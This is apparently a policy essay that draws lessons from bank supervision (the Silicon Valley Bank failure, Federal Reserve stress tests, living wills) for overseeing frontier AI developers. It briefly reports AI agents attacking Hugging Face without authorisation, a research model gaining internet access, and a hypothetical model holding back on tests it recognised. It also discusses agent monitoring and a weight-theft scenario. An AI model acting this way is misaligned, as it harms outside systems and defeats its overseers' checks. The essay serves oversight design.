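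Meanwhile, interest rates rose by more than four percentage points between March and December 2022. This reduced the market value of the bank's bonds, and start-ups withdrew deposits as new investment dried up. The bank had been removing its hedges, which would have protected its income against rising rates. In June, surveillance staff in Washington listed it among the banks with the largest unrecognised losses.

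The bank's own stress tests also showed that it might run out of cash in a crisis. By 31 August the projected thirty-day shortfall was about $18 billion, according to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure (SVBFG was the bank's parent company). That month supervisors had lowered the bank's liquidity grade only from 1 to 2, which still meant satisfactory. In October the bank changed its stress-test assumptions, which cut its estimated need for cash by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew and planned to check the new assumptions in 2023.

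In November 2022, supervisors told Silicon Valley Bank that its interest rate models were unreliable. They also planned to lower its market risk grade from 2 to 3, but decided to wait for the formal ratings in early 2023. On 14 February 2023, staff briefed the Federal Reserve's governors on rising rates and used the bank as an example. Its unrecognised losses had reached 110 percent of its capital by the previous autumn.

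On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2 billion. The next day, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the day after. When California's banking regulator closed it on 10 March, its overall grade was still 3, which is meant for banks that are unlikely to fail.

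### Failing to see and failing to act

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the failure blames the agency's supervisors for underestimating the bank's weaknesses and for not making it fix the ones they found. An AI supervisor would need different remedies for these two problems. Better information helps officials notice a danger, but it does little if they already know about it and keep waiting to act.

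Supervisors missed some of the danger because they were focused on other risks. A computer model calculated the recommended hours for each subject, which for 2019 were 3,920 for credit and 50 for liquidity. The Federal Reserve had designed the model for community banks, which have less than $10 billion in assets. Sometimes one examiner had two or three weeks to review the bank's interest rate risk, investments, liquidity and models.

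The new team had far more time and spent 24,719 hours on the bank in 2022. But it mostly studied how the bank managed its risks. It found that the bank's liquidity stress tests were badly designed, yet didn't conclude that the bank might be short of cash. The earlier team had made the opposite mistake by treating good financial results as evidence of good management.

The new team also discussed a full examination of interest rate risk in 2022 but prioritized governance and liquidity. It postponed the examination until May 2023 according to the Federal Reserve OIG, or the third quarter according to the Federal Reserve, and the bank failed before either date.

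The bank's 31 open findings show how widely supervisors had spread their attention. Fifteen were about technology, data or outside suppliers, six were about liquidity, and only one was about interest rates. Some of the fifteen were serious, but a bank with 31 things to fix may not know which one could destroy it. The Board of Governors, which oversees the supervisors, didn't notice the problem either, and rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022.

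Supervisors also delayed acting. In February 2021 examiners told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to fix problems, about its technology. They dropped it because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it. Later that year, the new team was reluctant to contradict a satisfactory rating the old team had issued in May. In August 2022 supervisors planned another memorandum, about the board and senior managers, but still hadn't issued it when the bank failed seven months later.

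Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticising them. No written policy required this. The agency concluded that its approach had been "too deliberative" and too dependent on consensus.

Tarullo gives three reasons for caution about this kind of story. The public sees supervisors' work mainly when a bank fails, so nobody can count the banks they saved. Decisions that were difficult at the time look foolish once the outcome is known. And the people who write official reviews choose which facts to include, and may want to protect or blame someone. Barr, for example, led the Federal Reserve's review after running its supervision for the eight months before the bank failed, and the review attributes the failure partly to policies that began under Barr's predecessor.

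These cautions apply more to some criticisms than to others. Few people in 2021 expected interest rates to rise so quickly, so it is unfair to fault supervisors for not foreseeing it. But by late 2022 rates had risen, the bank had reported its cash shortfall, and supervisors knew it had changed its assumptions, so they could have acted without hindsight. It is less clear that acting would have saved the bank, since a harsh order in November might have started the same run.

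### How quickly an AI examination goes out of date

An ability that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(I/T) over the I months between examinations. For example, an ability that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, because 2^(12/6) = 4.

METR's time horizon is a widely used measure of AI ability. METR estimates how long each of a set of software tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months.

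| Time between examinations | Growth if ability doubles every 7 months | Growth if ability doubles every 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.6 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 6.9 times |
| 18 months | 5.9 times | 18 times |

The last two rows show the longest intervals that US law normally allows between full bank examinations. By comparison, Silicon Valley Bank's assets doubled about every 23 months (roughly 43 percent growth a year), and its supervisors still fell behind.

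Slow decisions make the problem worse. If examinations are I months apart, the ability doubles every T months, and officials take D months to act on what they find, the ability grows by a factor of 2^((I+D)/T) between one examination and the response to the next. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors took about nine and a half months to lower its grades after their liquidity findings. With the same delay, yearly examinations and a doubling time of 4.3 months, the ability would grow 32-fold. Quarterly examinations would reduce that to 7.5-fold, still slightly more than yearly examinations with immediate decisions. Quarterly examinations with decisions within a month would keep growth just under twofold.

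The doubling time seems to be one of the more reliable parts of this calculation. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. A 10 percent error in the 4.3-month figure would put yearly growth between about 5.8 and 8.6 times. The estimated horizons of individual models were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could more than double them or cut them by more than half.

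Progress also comes in jumps. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. But Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The uncertainty ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Supervisors may therefore be least sure of models' abilities when those abilities are growing fastest.

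Ability is not the same as risk, so the table doesn't show that a model becomes 6.9 times as dangerous in a year. Equal growth in the time horizon can also mean different things. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. If a cyberattack takes an expert 40 hours, raising a model's time horizon from 1 hour to 5 may add little danger, while raising it from 20 hours to 40 may add a lot.

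A model's risk can also change while its abilities stay the same. A company can make a model safer by improving its monitoring, or more dangerous in an afternoon by giving it internet access. The arithmetic helps a supervisor decide how soon to recheck an old test result, but the supervisor also has to know when the company changes how it uses the model.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 lasted several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI carried out an audit that month, two months after its engineers first noticed unauthorised traffic. The outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They published their account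 on 26 August.

Anthropic took longer to discover one of the four break-ins it disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. That break-in happened in January, and staff found it only in August. If time horizons doubled every 4.3 months, the time horizon of a developer's best models would have roughly tripled in those seven months.

No practical schedule of examinations would have caught an attack that lasted a few days. The company has to detect such an attack itself, and examiners can check beforehand whether it can. Examinations might have shortened OpenAI's two-month delay and Anthropic's seven-month one. An examiner who visited OpenAI in June and asked about unexplained network traffic might have prompted the audit a month earlier, and quarterly searches of Anthropic's test records might have found the January case by spring.

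OpenAI also paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company has built a system for halting models in an emergency.

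The pauses show that a leading developer can stop important work for a week or two and then resume. But OpenAI decided when to stop, what to include and when the problem was solved, so the pauses don't show that a developer would stop whenever a supervisor thought it should.

OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews are well placed, because each step gives the model more users and more chances to do harm. But the July attack happened during an evaluation, and the September pause followed an incident with a research model, so both incidents occurred before the first review would normally take place. A supervisor that copied OpenAI's stages would need to add an earlier review, before a new model gets tools or network access for training and testing.

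### Examining by the calendar or after an event

Examinations on a fixed schedule are the easiest to plan. Staff know when they will be busy, and every company gets the same treatment. A supervisor also needs some examinations that no specific event has prompted, because many problems develop gradually. A safety team might lose one person a month for a year without any single departure seeming important.

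Frequent examinations take a lot of staff time, though. If each takes six weeks, quarterly examinations would occupy a team for 24 weeks a year, not counting follow-up to check whether the company fixed any problems. Companies can also prepare for examinations when they know the dates. Before its collapse in 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers used an accounting trick to remove as much as $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of each quarter, when it had to report. An AI company could similarly postpone a risky experiment until the examiners had left.

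The alternative is to examine a company when something changes. Rules could require it to notify the supervisor 30 days before starting an unusually large training run, and again before giving a new model to staff outside the research team. Other events, such as a security breach or a decision to switch off a safeguard, could require notice within a day. The supervisor would then choose between a phone call and a full examination. This takes less work than examining everything frequently, and focuses the supervisor on the moments when risk is most likely to change.

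Event triggers work badly if the event is defined too narrowly or the trigger takes effect too late. Silicon Valley Bank first passed $100 billion in assets in December 2020, but the rules used its average over four quarters, so the stricter regime formally began months later. Supervisors couldn't easily prepare, because their leaders worried about imposing large-bank requirements on a smaller bank too early. The new supervisory team reached full strength 20 months after that December. In that time, an AI ability that doubled every 4.3 months would grow 25-fold.

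An AI supervisor should assign staff before a company reaches the threshold for stricter oversight, though it could do so without applying the stricter rules early. If a company forecasts that it will cross the threshold in nine months, the supervisor can begin hiring now and ask the company to show how it will comply.

AI companies could also avoid a trigger by changing how they describe their work. A company that updates a model every week might never start a "new" training run, and one that calls every employee a researcher might never move a model from research to staff use. Triggers would be harder to avoid if they were based on observable facts, such as the number of people with access to a model, the total computing power used on it since the last review, and whether it can reach the internet.

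### Live data and false alarms

Supervisors of large banks already read internal reports every week or month between examinations. An AI supervisor could receive data daily, such as how many agents are running, how many can reach outside systems, and what share of their work the company monitors. This would reveal some changes within hours, but it would require secure connections to every company, engineers to maintain them, and people with time to read the results.

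Suppose Halden, the imaginary developer whose agents complete 10 million tasks a month, sent the supervisor every alert from its monitor. If the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless task in a thousand, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms a month. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 1,670 hours, or the full-time work of ten people. If there were five real incidents and the monitor caught them all, only about one alert in 2,000 would be real, and the supervisor's staff would soon expect every alert to be false.

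The supervisor would do better to leave the individual alerts to Halden and receive a few totals. A sudden fall in the share of tasks monitored, or in the number of alerts, might mean someone had changed the system. The supervisor could check a random sample of alerts each month to see whether Halden was handling them properly.

Supervisors can have good data and not act on it. The Federal Reserve's surveillance staff put Silicon Valley Bank's parent company on a watch list in June 2022 and kept warning about rising interest rates, but the team responsible for the bank didn't change its priorities. Someone has to be responsible for answering each warning in writing within a fixed time, even if the answer is that the warning doesn't matter.

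### Actions agreed in advance

Supervisors could also plan their response before a problem occurs. Mehta proposes that groups of government and outside experts keep plans ready for different kinds of AI emergency, with measures such as cutting a model's network connection or removing people's access to it. Each group would know in advance that it was responsible for responding.

In 1991, Congress introduced automatic responses to falling bank capital to stop officials from leaving insolvent savings institutions open in the hope that they would recover. If a bank's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets falls below 8 percent, it must limit its growth and normally has 45 days to produce a plan for raising more capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators normally have to take it over within 90 days.

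The system depends on a bank's reported capital, which often falls too late. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund after the 2008 crisis, partly because capital can look healthy until a bank is in serious trouble. At Silicon Valley Bank, the automatic measures never applied before the run. The bank's reported capital at the end of 2022 was about $15 billion, but Tarullo cites a calculation that it was minus $3 billion at market prices.

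AI has no equivalent of capital, so automatic responses would have to depend on specific events. The table gives some possible examples.

| Event | Automatic response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The company monitors less than 99 percent of its agents' tasks in a day | Unmonitored agents stop working | The company restores monitoring |
| An agent enters an outside system without permission | Similar work stops, and the company saves the records and tells the supervisor within 24 hours | After three days, unless the supervisor orders a longer stop |
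| A model passes a danger threshold that the supervisor set in advance | Only safety and security staff may use it | The supervisor has checked the safeguards |
| The company misses a deadline for fixing a serious fault | The affected model may not get more users or tools | Examiners confirm the repair |

The last row would address the delay at Silicon Valley Bank most directly. When the bank failed, its oldest open finding dated from June 2019, nearly four years earlier. The Federal Reserve's reviewers suggested that supervisors could have restricted the bank's risk-taking while it fixed its management. An automatic restriction would have done this without another round of meetings. But examiners might respond by setting very long deadlines, or by mentioning faults informally so that no deadline applied. Their superiors would need to watch for both.

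False alarms are more disruptive when the response is automatic. For example, a trigger might stop some of a company's work for three days, catching 90 percent of dangerous weeks but also going off in 5 percent of safe ones. Five companies have 260 company-weeks in a year. If two of those weeks were dangerous, the trigger would catch 1.8 on average and produce about 13 false alarms, or seven for every real one. Each company would lose about eight days of the affected work a year to false alarms.

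Eight days is less than OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 combined, so the industry could probably tolerate it if the stops covered only some work. The stops might not be worthwhile if the trigger mostly prevented minor incidents, but they might be well worth it if the trigger had a real chance of preventing a catastrophe. The supervisor should use less disruptive, reversible responses when the evidence is weak, and save long or company-wide stops for stronger evidence. It should also publish how often each trigger was wrong. Otherwise companies will complain about every false alarm, and officials may quietly raise the threshold until the trigger never goes off.

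Automatic responses also give companies a reason to hide bad news. An engineer who knows that reporting an incident will stop a colleague's project for three days may decide that an event doesn't count as one. The penalty for concealing an incident therefore has to be much worse than the pause, and the supervisor needs its own way of finding incidents, such as searching a sample of the company's records.

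Officials should still be able to cancel a response that makes no sense, such as a stop that would interrupt repairs to the fault that caused it. But a senior official should have to approve the exception and record the reason within a day. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors who wanted to act had to keep collecting evidence while the bank carried on as before. Under this arrangement, the restriction would already be in place, and officials who wanted to lift it would have to justify doing so.

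## Running a stress test

Supervisors can also look for weaknesses before anything goes wrong, by estimating how a company would cope with a disaster. American regulators first did this for the country's largest banks in early 2009, well into the financial crisis. Investors couldn't tell how much the banks would lose on mortgages, and the banks couldn't give them a convincing estimate. So investors assumed the worst and sold bank shares, which made it harder for the banks to raise the capital that might have reassured them.

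### The test of 2009

*Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) describes five elements of that first test, which covered 19 firms. Barr worked at the Treasury when the test was run.

1. Regulators wrote a severe but plausible scenario. The recession was deeper and longer than forecasters expected, and house prices kept falling sharply.
2. They built models to estimate each firm's losses in that scenario, and went through the details with the firms.
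3. They calculated how much capital each firm would need to survive the scenario and keep lending.
4. They published the scenario, the basic method and each firm's results.
5. They judged how well each firm's managers planned its capital.

The second step is mostly multiplying loan balances by loss rates. In the 2026 test, according to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), banks would lose 17.1 percent of their credit card loans and 1.5 percent of their ordinary US mortgages over nine quarters. A bank with $10 billion of each would lose about $1.9 billion. Choosing the rates is the difficult part, and modellers can use records of how millions of borrowers behaved in earlier recessions.

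In 2009, regulators found that ten of the 19 firms needed more capital, $75 billion in total, and gave them six months to raise it. Nine raised the money privately. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, got additional money from the Treasury. After regulators published the results in May, bank shares recovered and the cost of insuring against a large bank's default fell to its level before the worst of the crisis, though lending took longer to recover.

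The government was also guaranteeing banks' borrowing and the Federal Reserve was lending heavily, so the improvement can't be attributed to the test alone. But the test did change how supervisors worked. Feldberg (2024), a Federal Reserve analyst during the test, told Congress that supervisors had previously concentrated on a bank's condition at one point in time. The test let them also examine what might happen to the bank next.

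### Why public money made the test honest

In October 2008, Congress gave the Treasury $700 billion to spend on the crisis. If a bank failed the test and couldn't raise capital from investors, the Treasury could supply it. Judge argues that this was critical to making the test rigorous and credible, because regulators hesitate to publish bad news about banks unless they can contain the consequences. The money let regulators announce the capital shortfalls and a way to fill them at the same time. Without it, announcing that ten large banks were short of capital might have started runs on them.

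European regulators didn't have that advantage. In July 2010 they published stress tests of 91 banks. Only seven failed, with a combined capital shortfall of 3.5 billion euros. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the 2011 test but needed a rescue within three months.

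The European Union had no common fund for recapitalising banks, and some governments couldn't afford to do it alone. That fits Judge's argument but doesn't prove it, because the 2010 test also ignored most possible losses on government bonds and so would have been too easy even with a common fund. But regulators may have chosen an easy test partly because they couldn't have dealt with the results of a hard one.

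### How the test became a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve made the tests annual from 2011. It began to estimate most losses with its own models, using detailed data from the banks, and to make the scenarios harsher in good times. Unemployment in the severe scenario has to reach at least 10 percent, so it must rise by at least 6 points if it starts at 4 percent but can rise by as few as 3 if it starts at 7 percent.

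A bank could fail the stress test because it had too little capital or because the Federal Reserve objected to the quality of its planning (a "qualitative objection"). In either case, the Federal Reserve could stop the bank from paying more to its shareholders. In 2014, it rejected Citigroup's plan on qualitative grounds, although Citigroup had enough capital to pass the numerical test.

Banks complained that these objections were subjective. In 2020 the Federal Reserve dropped them, moved the review of planning into ordinary examinations, and introduced the stress capital buffer. This is the extra capital a large bank must hold because of its projected losses:

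Stress capital buffer = largest fall in the capital ratio during the test + one year's planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets

The buffer is at least 2.5 percent. It comes on top of a 4.5 percent minimum, and the largest banks have a further surcharge.

Suppose a bank has $60 billion in capital and $500 billion in risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio is 12 percent. It plans to pay $2.5 billion in dividends over a year, or 0.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The table shows its capital requirement after a mild stress test result and after a severe one.

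| | Mild result | Severe result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest capital ratio in the test | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fall from 12% | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Fall plus dividends | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Stress capital buffer | 2.5% (the floor) | 3.5% |
| Total requirement | 7.0%, or $35 billion | 8.0%, or $40 billion |

The bank has plenty of capital either way. If its capital later fell below the total, the bank could stay open but would have to limit dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

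Once the test set a binding requirement, the Federal Reserve had less freedom to adjust for a particular bank's business, a drawback that Barr thinks people underestimated at the time.

### The 2026 test

The latest scenario is a severe global recession in which US unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026). Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock.

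All 32 banks stayed above their minimum requirements. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected total losses of $708 billion, but the banks' combined capital ratio fell only from 12.8 percent to 11.2 percent. The fall was small because the models also projected $719 billion in revenue, after operating costs, over the same nine quarters, which is about the same as the projected losses.

The falls in capital ratios varied widely around the average. The ratio fell by 0.3 points at PNC, a big regional bank, by 4.5 points at First Citizens, and by 8.2 points at Deutsche Bank's American business. At 20 of the 32 banks it fell by less than 2.5 points, so unless those banks planned large dividends, the floor rather than the test result would have determined their capital buffer.

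None of these results changed a bank's requirement, because the Federal Reserve had voted in February 2026 to keep existing buffers until 2027 so it could first revise its models in response to public comments. *DFAST 2026* (2026), an analysis of the results, calculates that the freeze prevented possible reductions at 16 banks and an increase at First Citizens.

The choice of scenario also limits what the test can find. Silicon Valley Bank failed before it was due to take its first test, but the test might not have caught its main problem. The severe scenario for 2022 had interest rates staying low, which would have protected the value of the bank's bonds. The 2026 scenario has rates falling, so it doesn't test for a rise either. Feldberg recommends using several scenarios. While Barr ran supervision, the Federal Reserve tried some extra ones, including high inflation during a recession and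 the failure of large financial firms that aren't banks, but these didn't affect any bank's buffer.

### The quarrel over openness

For years the Federal Reserve described its models in general terms but kept some details secret. A bank might learn in June that it needed several billion dollars more capital, without being able to work out exactly why. On 23 December 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would open the models to public comment, citing changes in administrative law. Banking and business groups sued the next day. Reason (2024) quotes their complaint that the system "produces vacillating and unexplained requirements and restrictions on bank capital".

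The banks argue on legal grounds that the models effectively set a binding rule, which federal agencies normally have to publish in draft and consider comments on. SIFMA (2026) calls more openness critical to the Federal Reserve's compliance with the law. Bowman also supports more openness as a matter of fairness. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, Bowman acknowledged that the threat of litigation had prompted the reforms, but argued that they would also address unstable requirements and the lack of an appeals process.

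*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. The Fed will now ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. It will also base each bank's buffer on the average of two years' results. It expects averaging to halve the yearly swings in requirements. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) reports that the averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only models that have been through public comment.

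Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, has one especially concrete worry, which is that banks will game the test, as some already have. In the late 2010s some banks bought "macro hedges", financial contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the test's. Suppose a bank pays $20 million for a three-month contract that would pay $2 billion if share prices halved. The contract is cheap because investors think such a crash is very unlikely. The test assumes that the crash begins straight away, so the bank's projected losses fall by $2 billion. But in a real downturn share prices might slide for a year. The contract would then expire before they had halved, and a new one might cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

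These hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars without giving them lasting protection. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice. Banks were able to do this while parts of the models were secret because they could guess that every scenario would include a deep recession. So secrecy isn't enough to prevent gaming, but publishing the details would make it easier. Even Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor who accepted the buffer freeze, acknowledged that banks might rearrange their balance sheets if they saw a scenario early, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

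Barr also expects public comment to make the models rigid, as happened with an earlier published stress test that helped set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which backed much of the American mortgage market. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen (2015) found that the companies' regulator never updated the test's model of mortgage defaults while the rule was in force, and that its house price scenario wasn't severe enough. Both companies kept passing the test. The government took them over in September 2008 and eventually put about $190 billion into them.

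Comments could also bias the models toward underestimating losses. Suppose the models overestimate a bank's losses by $1 billion on each of five kinds of loan, and underestimate them by $1 billion on each of five others. The errors cancel out. If the bank points out only the first five and the Federal Reserve corrects them, projected losses will be $5 billion too low. Academics and campaigners could look for the other five errors, but they don't have the bank's data.

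The banks still have a reasonable complaint. In the earlier example, a severe result required $5 billion more capital than a mild one, and a company should be able to check and challenge a calculation that can raise its requirement by that much. But the Federal Reserve uses the same test to search for weaknesses and to set a legal requirement. The search works better if banks can't prepare for it, while a legal requirement should be one they can predict.

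Barr would therefore separate the capital buffers from the stress tests. Ordinary published rules would set the buffers, at a level that kept total capital about the same, and supervisors would be free to change the tests. Capital requirements would then fit individual banks less well, although the Federal Reserve could still order a bank to hold more capital in exceptional cases. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official quoted by 鲍, also wants the tests to become a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

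I find this persuasive, and an AI supervisor could start there. It has no formula linking test results to requirements, so it would have nothing to undo. It should also avoid averaging results over two years. If a model's abilities can grow almost sevenfold in a year, last year's result is a poor guide to this year's danger.

### A stress test for a stolen model

Bank supervisors have already run a test similar to the one an AI supervisor would need. In 2024 the European Central Bank told 109 banks to assume that a cyberattack had got past their defences and damaged the databases of their main systems. The banks had to explain how they would respond and recover, and 28 also had to carry out a real recovery exercise. The results didn't directly affect the banks' capital requirements.

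An AI supervisor could build a similar test around the theft of a model's weights. In the scenario, a foreign intelligence service has recruited an engineer at each of the five leading developers. Each engineer has an ordinary login and copies the weights of the company's most capable unreleased model to an outside server. To avoid attention, the engineer sends the 1,000-gigabyte file at one megabyte a second, which takes about 11.6 days.

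Supervisors could safely simulate much of this. They would put a decoy file of random data, the same size as the real weights, where the weights are usually stored, and give a tester an engineer's login. Only one or two people at the company would know about the test. The tester would start copying the file, and the supervisors would record when someone noticed and when the connection was cut.

Every company faces the same theft, so the results are easy to compare. Suppose three companies stop it within two days, when the tester has at most 17 percent of the file. Halden, the imaginary developer from earlier, takes nine days and loses 78 percent, and the fifth company never notices. Part of a model is much less useful to a thief than the whole, so Halden would have narrowly avoided the worst outcome, but it would still have to explain why it took so much longer than the first three companies.

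The second half of the test would examine management. On a Saturday morning, the supervisor would tell Halden's executives to assume that the thief now has the complete model, and give them 48 hours to respond. The supervisor would check who can cut off the research computers without asking permission, whether anyone knows what the model can do without its safeguards, whom the executives would call in the government, and when they would tell the board. The supervisor should also find out what happens if the person with the authority to disconnect the computers is on a plane.

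This part carries over from banking particularly well because it doesn't require a precise measure of how dangerous the model is. It would also bring back something like the qualitative objection, since a company that stopped the copying quickly could still do badly if its executives spent the weekend arguing about who was in charge.

### What nobody can calculate or repair

The supervisor could measure how much of the file left the building, but it couldn't reliably estimate the resulting harm. If the thief used the model to break into between 10 and 1,000 organisations, and did between $1 million and $100 million of damage to each, the total would be between $10 million and $100 billion. The supervisor would have no past cases to narrow that range. It could still publish its guesses, as long as it didn't base a requirement on them.

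A company also can't hold a buffer that makes up for a theft, and the nearest equivalent is time. Copying Halden's whole file would have taken 11.6 days, and Halden would have stopped the thief after nine, so its margin was 2.6 days. If Halden cut the maximum speed for sending data out of that part of its network to a tenth, copying the file would take about 116 days and the margin would rise to 107. The supervisor could set a minimum margin and restrict a company's use of the model until the company met it.

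This would be a useful requirement, but much weaker than capital. A bank can use the same capital to cover losses from mortgages, fraud or something no scenario included, but a speed limit on outgoing data doesn't stop someone from carrying the file out on a portable drive. Capital also still helps after things have gone wrong, while a time margin doesn't help once the thief has the whole model.

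The lack of a public backstop might be the biggest problem. In 2009 the Treasury could have given a failing bank enough money to pass, but money alone can't make a company secure quickly. A supervisor who expected all five companies to fail might therefore be tempted to choose an easier scenario, as European regulators arguably did in 2010.

The government could provide a partial substitute by lending security engineers to a company that failed the test, or by offering it space in a well-protected data centre. It could also pay for hospitals and power companies to improve their own defences, which would help even if the theft had already happened. None of this would work as quickly or as completely as the $700 billion, but it would let supervisors announce some help along with a failing result.

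AI supervisors would also have the option of asking a developer to disconnect an unreleased model and store the weights offline for a month while it improves its security. Bank supervisors lack this option because a bank can't suspend its mortgages. Disconnecting a model would be expensive for the developer, but it would make a frank test less risky to run.

The supervisor would also need to publish the results differently. Naming the ten banks that were short of capital helped in 2009 because investors could then see which banks were sound, but naming the AI company that never noticed the theft would show thieves which company to target. The supervisor could publish the scenario and a general result straight away, then name the companies after they had fixed the faults. With only five companies, people would try to guess the names, so even the general result might have to wait if the faults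 were serious.

The supervisor should also expect something like the banks' hedges. If Halden knew the next test would involve a slow copy to an outside server, it could install an alarm for only that and neglect everything else. The supervisor should therefore keep the next scenario secret, though it could publish old ones. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) similarly argues that, for banks, more disclosure is usually better, but strategic behaviour means there can be too much.

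### Red teams and emergency exercises

In red-teaming, experts attack a system to find its faults. They might try to persuade a model to help with a weapon, or break into the company that made the model. Since 2014, under a Bank of England scheme called CBEST, hired testers have also used real attackers' methods on the live systems of banks and other financial firms.

A red team is better than a stress test at finding an unknown weakness. But its results depend heavily on who is attacking and how long they have, so they are hard to compare between companies. Red-teaming also often ends when the attackers get in. A stress test starts with the attack under way or already successful, and shows how the company responds. The first half of the theft test is like red-teaming, because a tester really copies a file, but every company faces the same attack.

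In an emergency exercise, people talk or act their way through a crisis. These exercises are cheap and can include several companies and government departments at once. They are good for discovering that two agencies each thought the other was in charge. However, people can say what they would do without doing it. An engineer says, "We'd cancel the login," and the discussion moves on. In a stress test, somebody would time the cancellation and check whether the login still worked afterwards.

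A supervisor with a small budget should probably begin with emergency exercises, which could be ready within weeks. Red teams could work throughout the year. The full stress test takes more preparation, so it might realistically run once or twice a year, with an extra test when a company's abilities or security change a lot.

### Starting from the disaster

All these methods depend on someone choosing the right crisis. A reverse stress test starts with the disaster and works backward to its possible causes. The Systemic Risk Centre calls reverse stress tests and exploratory scenarios excellent tools that supervisors should use more.

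Silicon Valley Bank could have assumed that it had run out of cash by Friday, then worked backward to find what might have caused it. One possible cause was customers withdrawing a quarter of its deposits in a day. A handful of worried investors could have set off withdrawals that would seem extreme at an ordinary bank, because Silicon Valley Bank's customers had mostly uninsured deposits and took advice from the same few investors. The bank could have seen this danger without predicting interest rates.

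Halden could start by assuming that its unreleased model is running on a criminal's computers, then work backwards to how that happened. Someone must have reached the weights, found a way to send them out and avoided the alarms. Suppose the safeguard against each step has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. But if one administrator's account controls all three safeguards, a thief who steals that account defeats them together, and the chance could be close to 1 in 10. Working backwards makes this kind of shared weakness easier to see.

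The method also works for a sudden jump in cyber ability. Suppose Halden discovers that a model its staff have used for six weeks can break into hospital networks on its own. Halden may have missed this because it ran its tests before the last round of training, because the testers gave the model worse tools than the staff did, or because the model recognised the test and held back. Each possibility points to a check Halden can run now, such as repeating the hacking tests on the finished model with the tools its staff use.

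Reverse stress tests need no loss model, and they are harder to game because companies have no single scenario to prepare for. But a company can only list the causes it thinks of, and its managers may prefer the ones that don't embarrass them. The engineers who run the systems should draft the list before executives see it. The supervisor could then compare the lists from all five companies. If four mention a stolen administrator's account and Halden doesn't, Halden has either solved the problem or overlooked it. The supervisor could find out which by making that theft the next common scenario.

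## Planning for a failed company or a dangerous model

Like a reverse stress test, a living will starts from a failure, but it describes what would happen next. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banking groups in the United States to write one showing how they could go through ordinary bankruptcy.

### What a living will contains

A bank starts by identifying its critical operations, the services whose sudden loss could threaten financial stability. Bank of New York Mellon, for example, settles most trades in US government bonds, so other firms would struggle to trade those bonds if it closed overnight. The plan then lists the legal entities each operation depends on. A large bank is a parent company with hundreds or thousands of subsidiaries, and the subsidiary that serves a customer may not employ the staff or own the software.

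Lehman Brothers had almost 3,000 legal entities when it filed for bankruptcy in September 2008. Its London business had been sending its cash to New York every evening, so on the Monday morning it had almost nothing left to pay its staff. A living will therefore has to estimate how much cash and capital each important subsidiary would need during a failure, and explain how the money would get there. It also has to identify when the board should file for bankruptcy, which must be while there is still enough money to carry out the plan.

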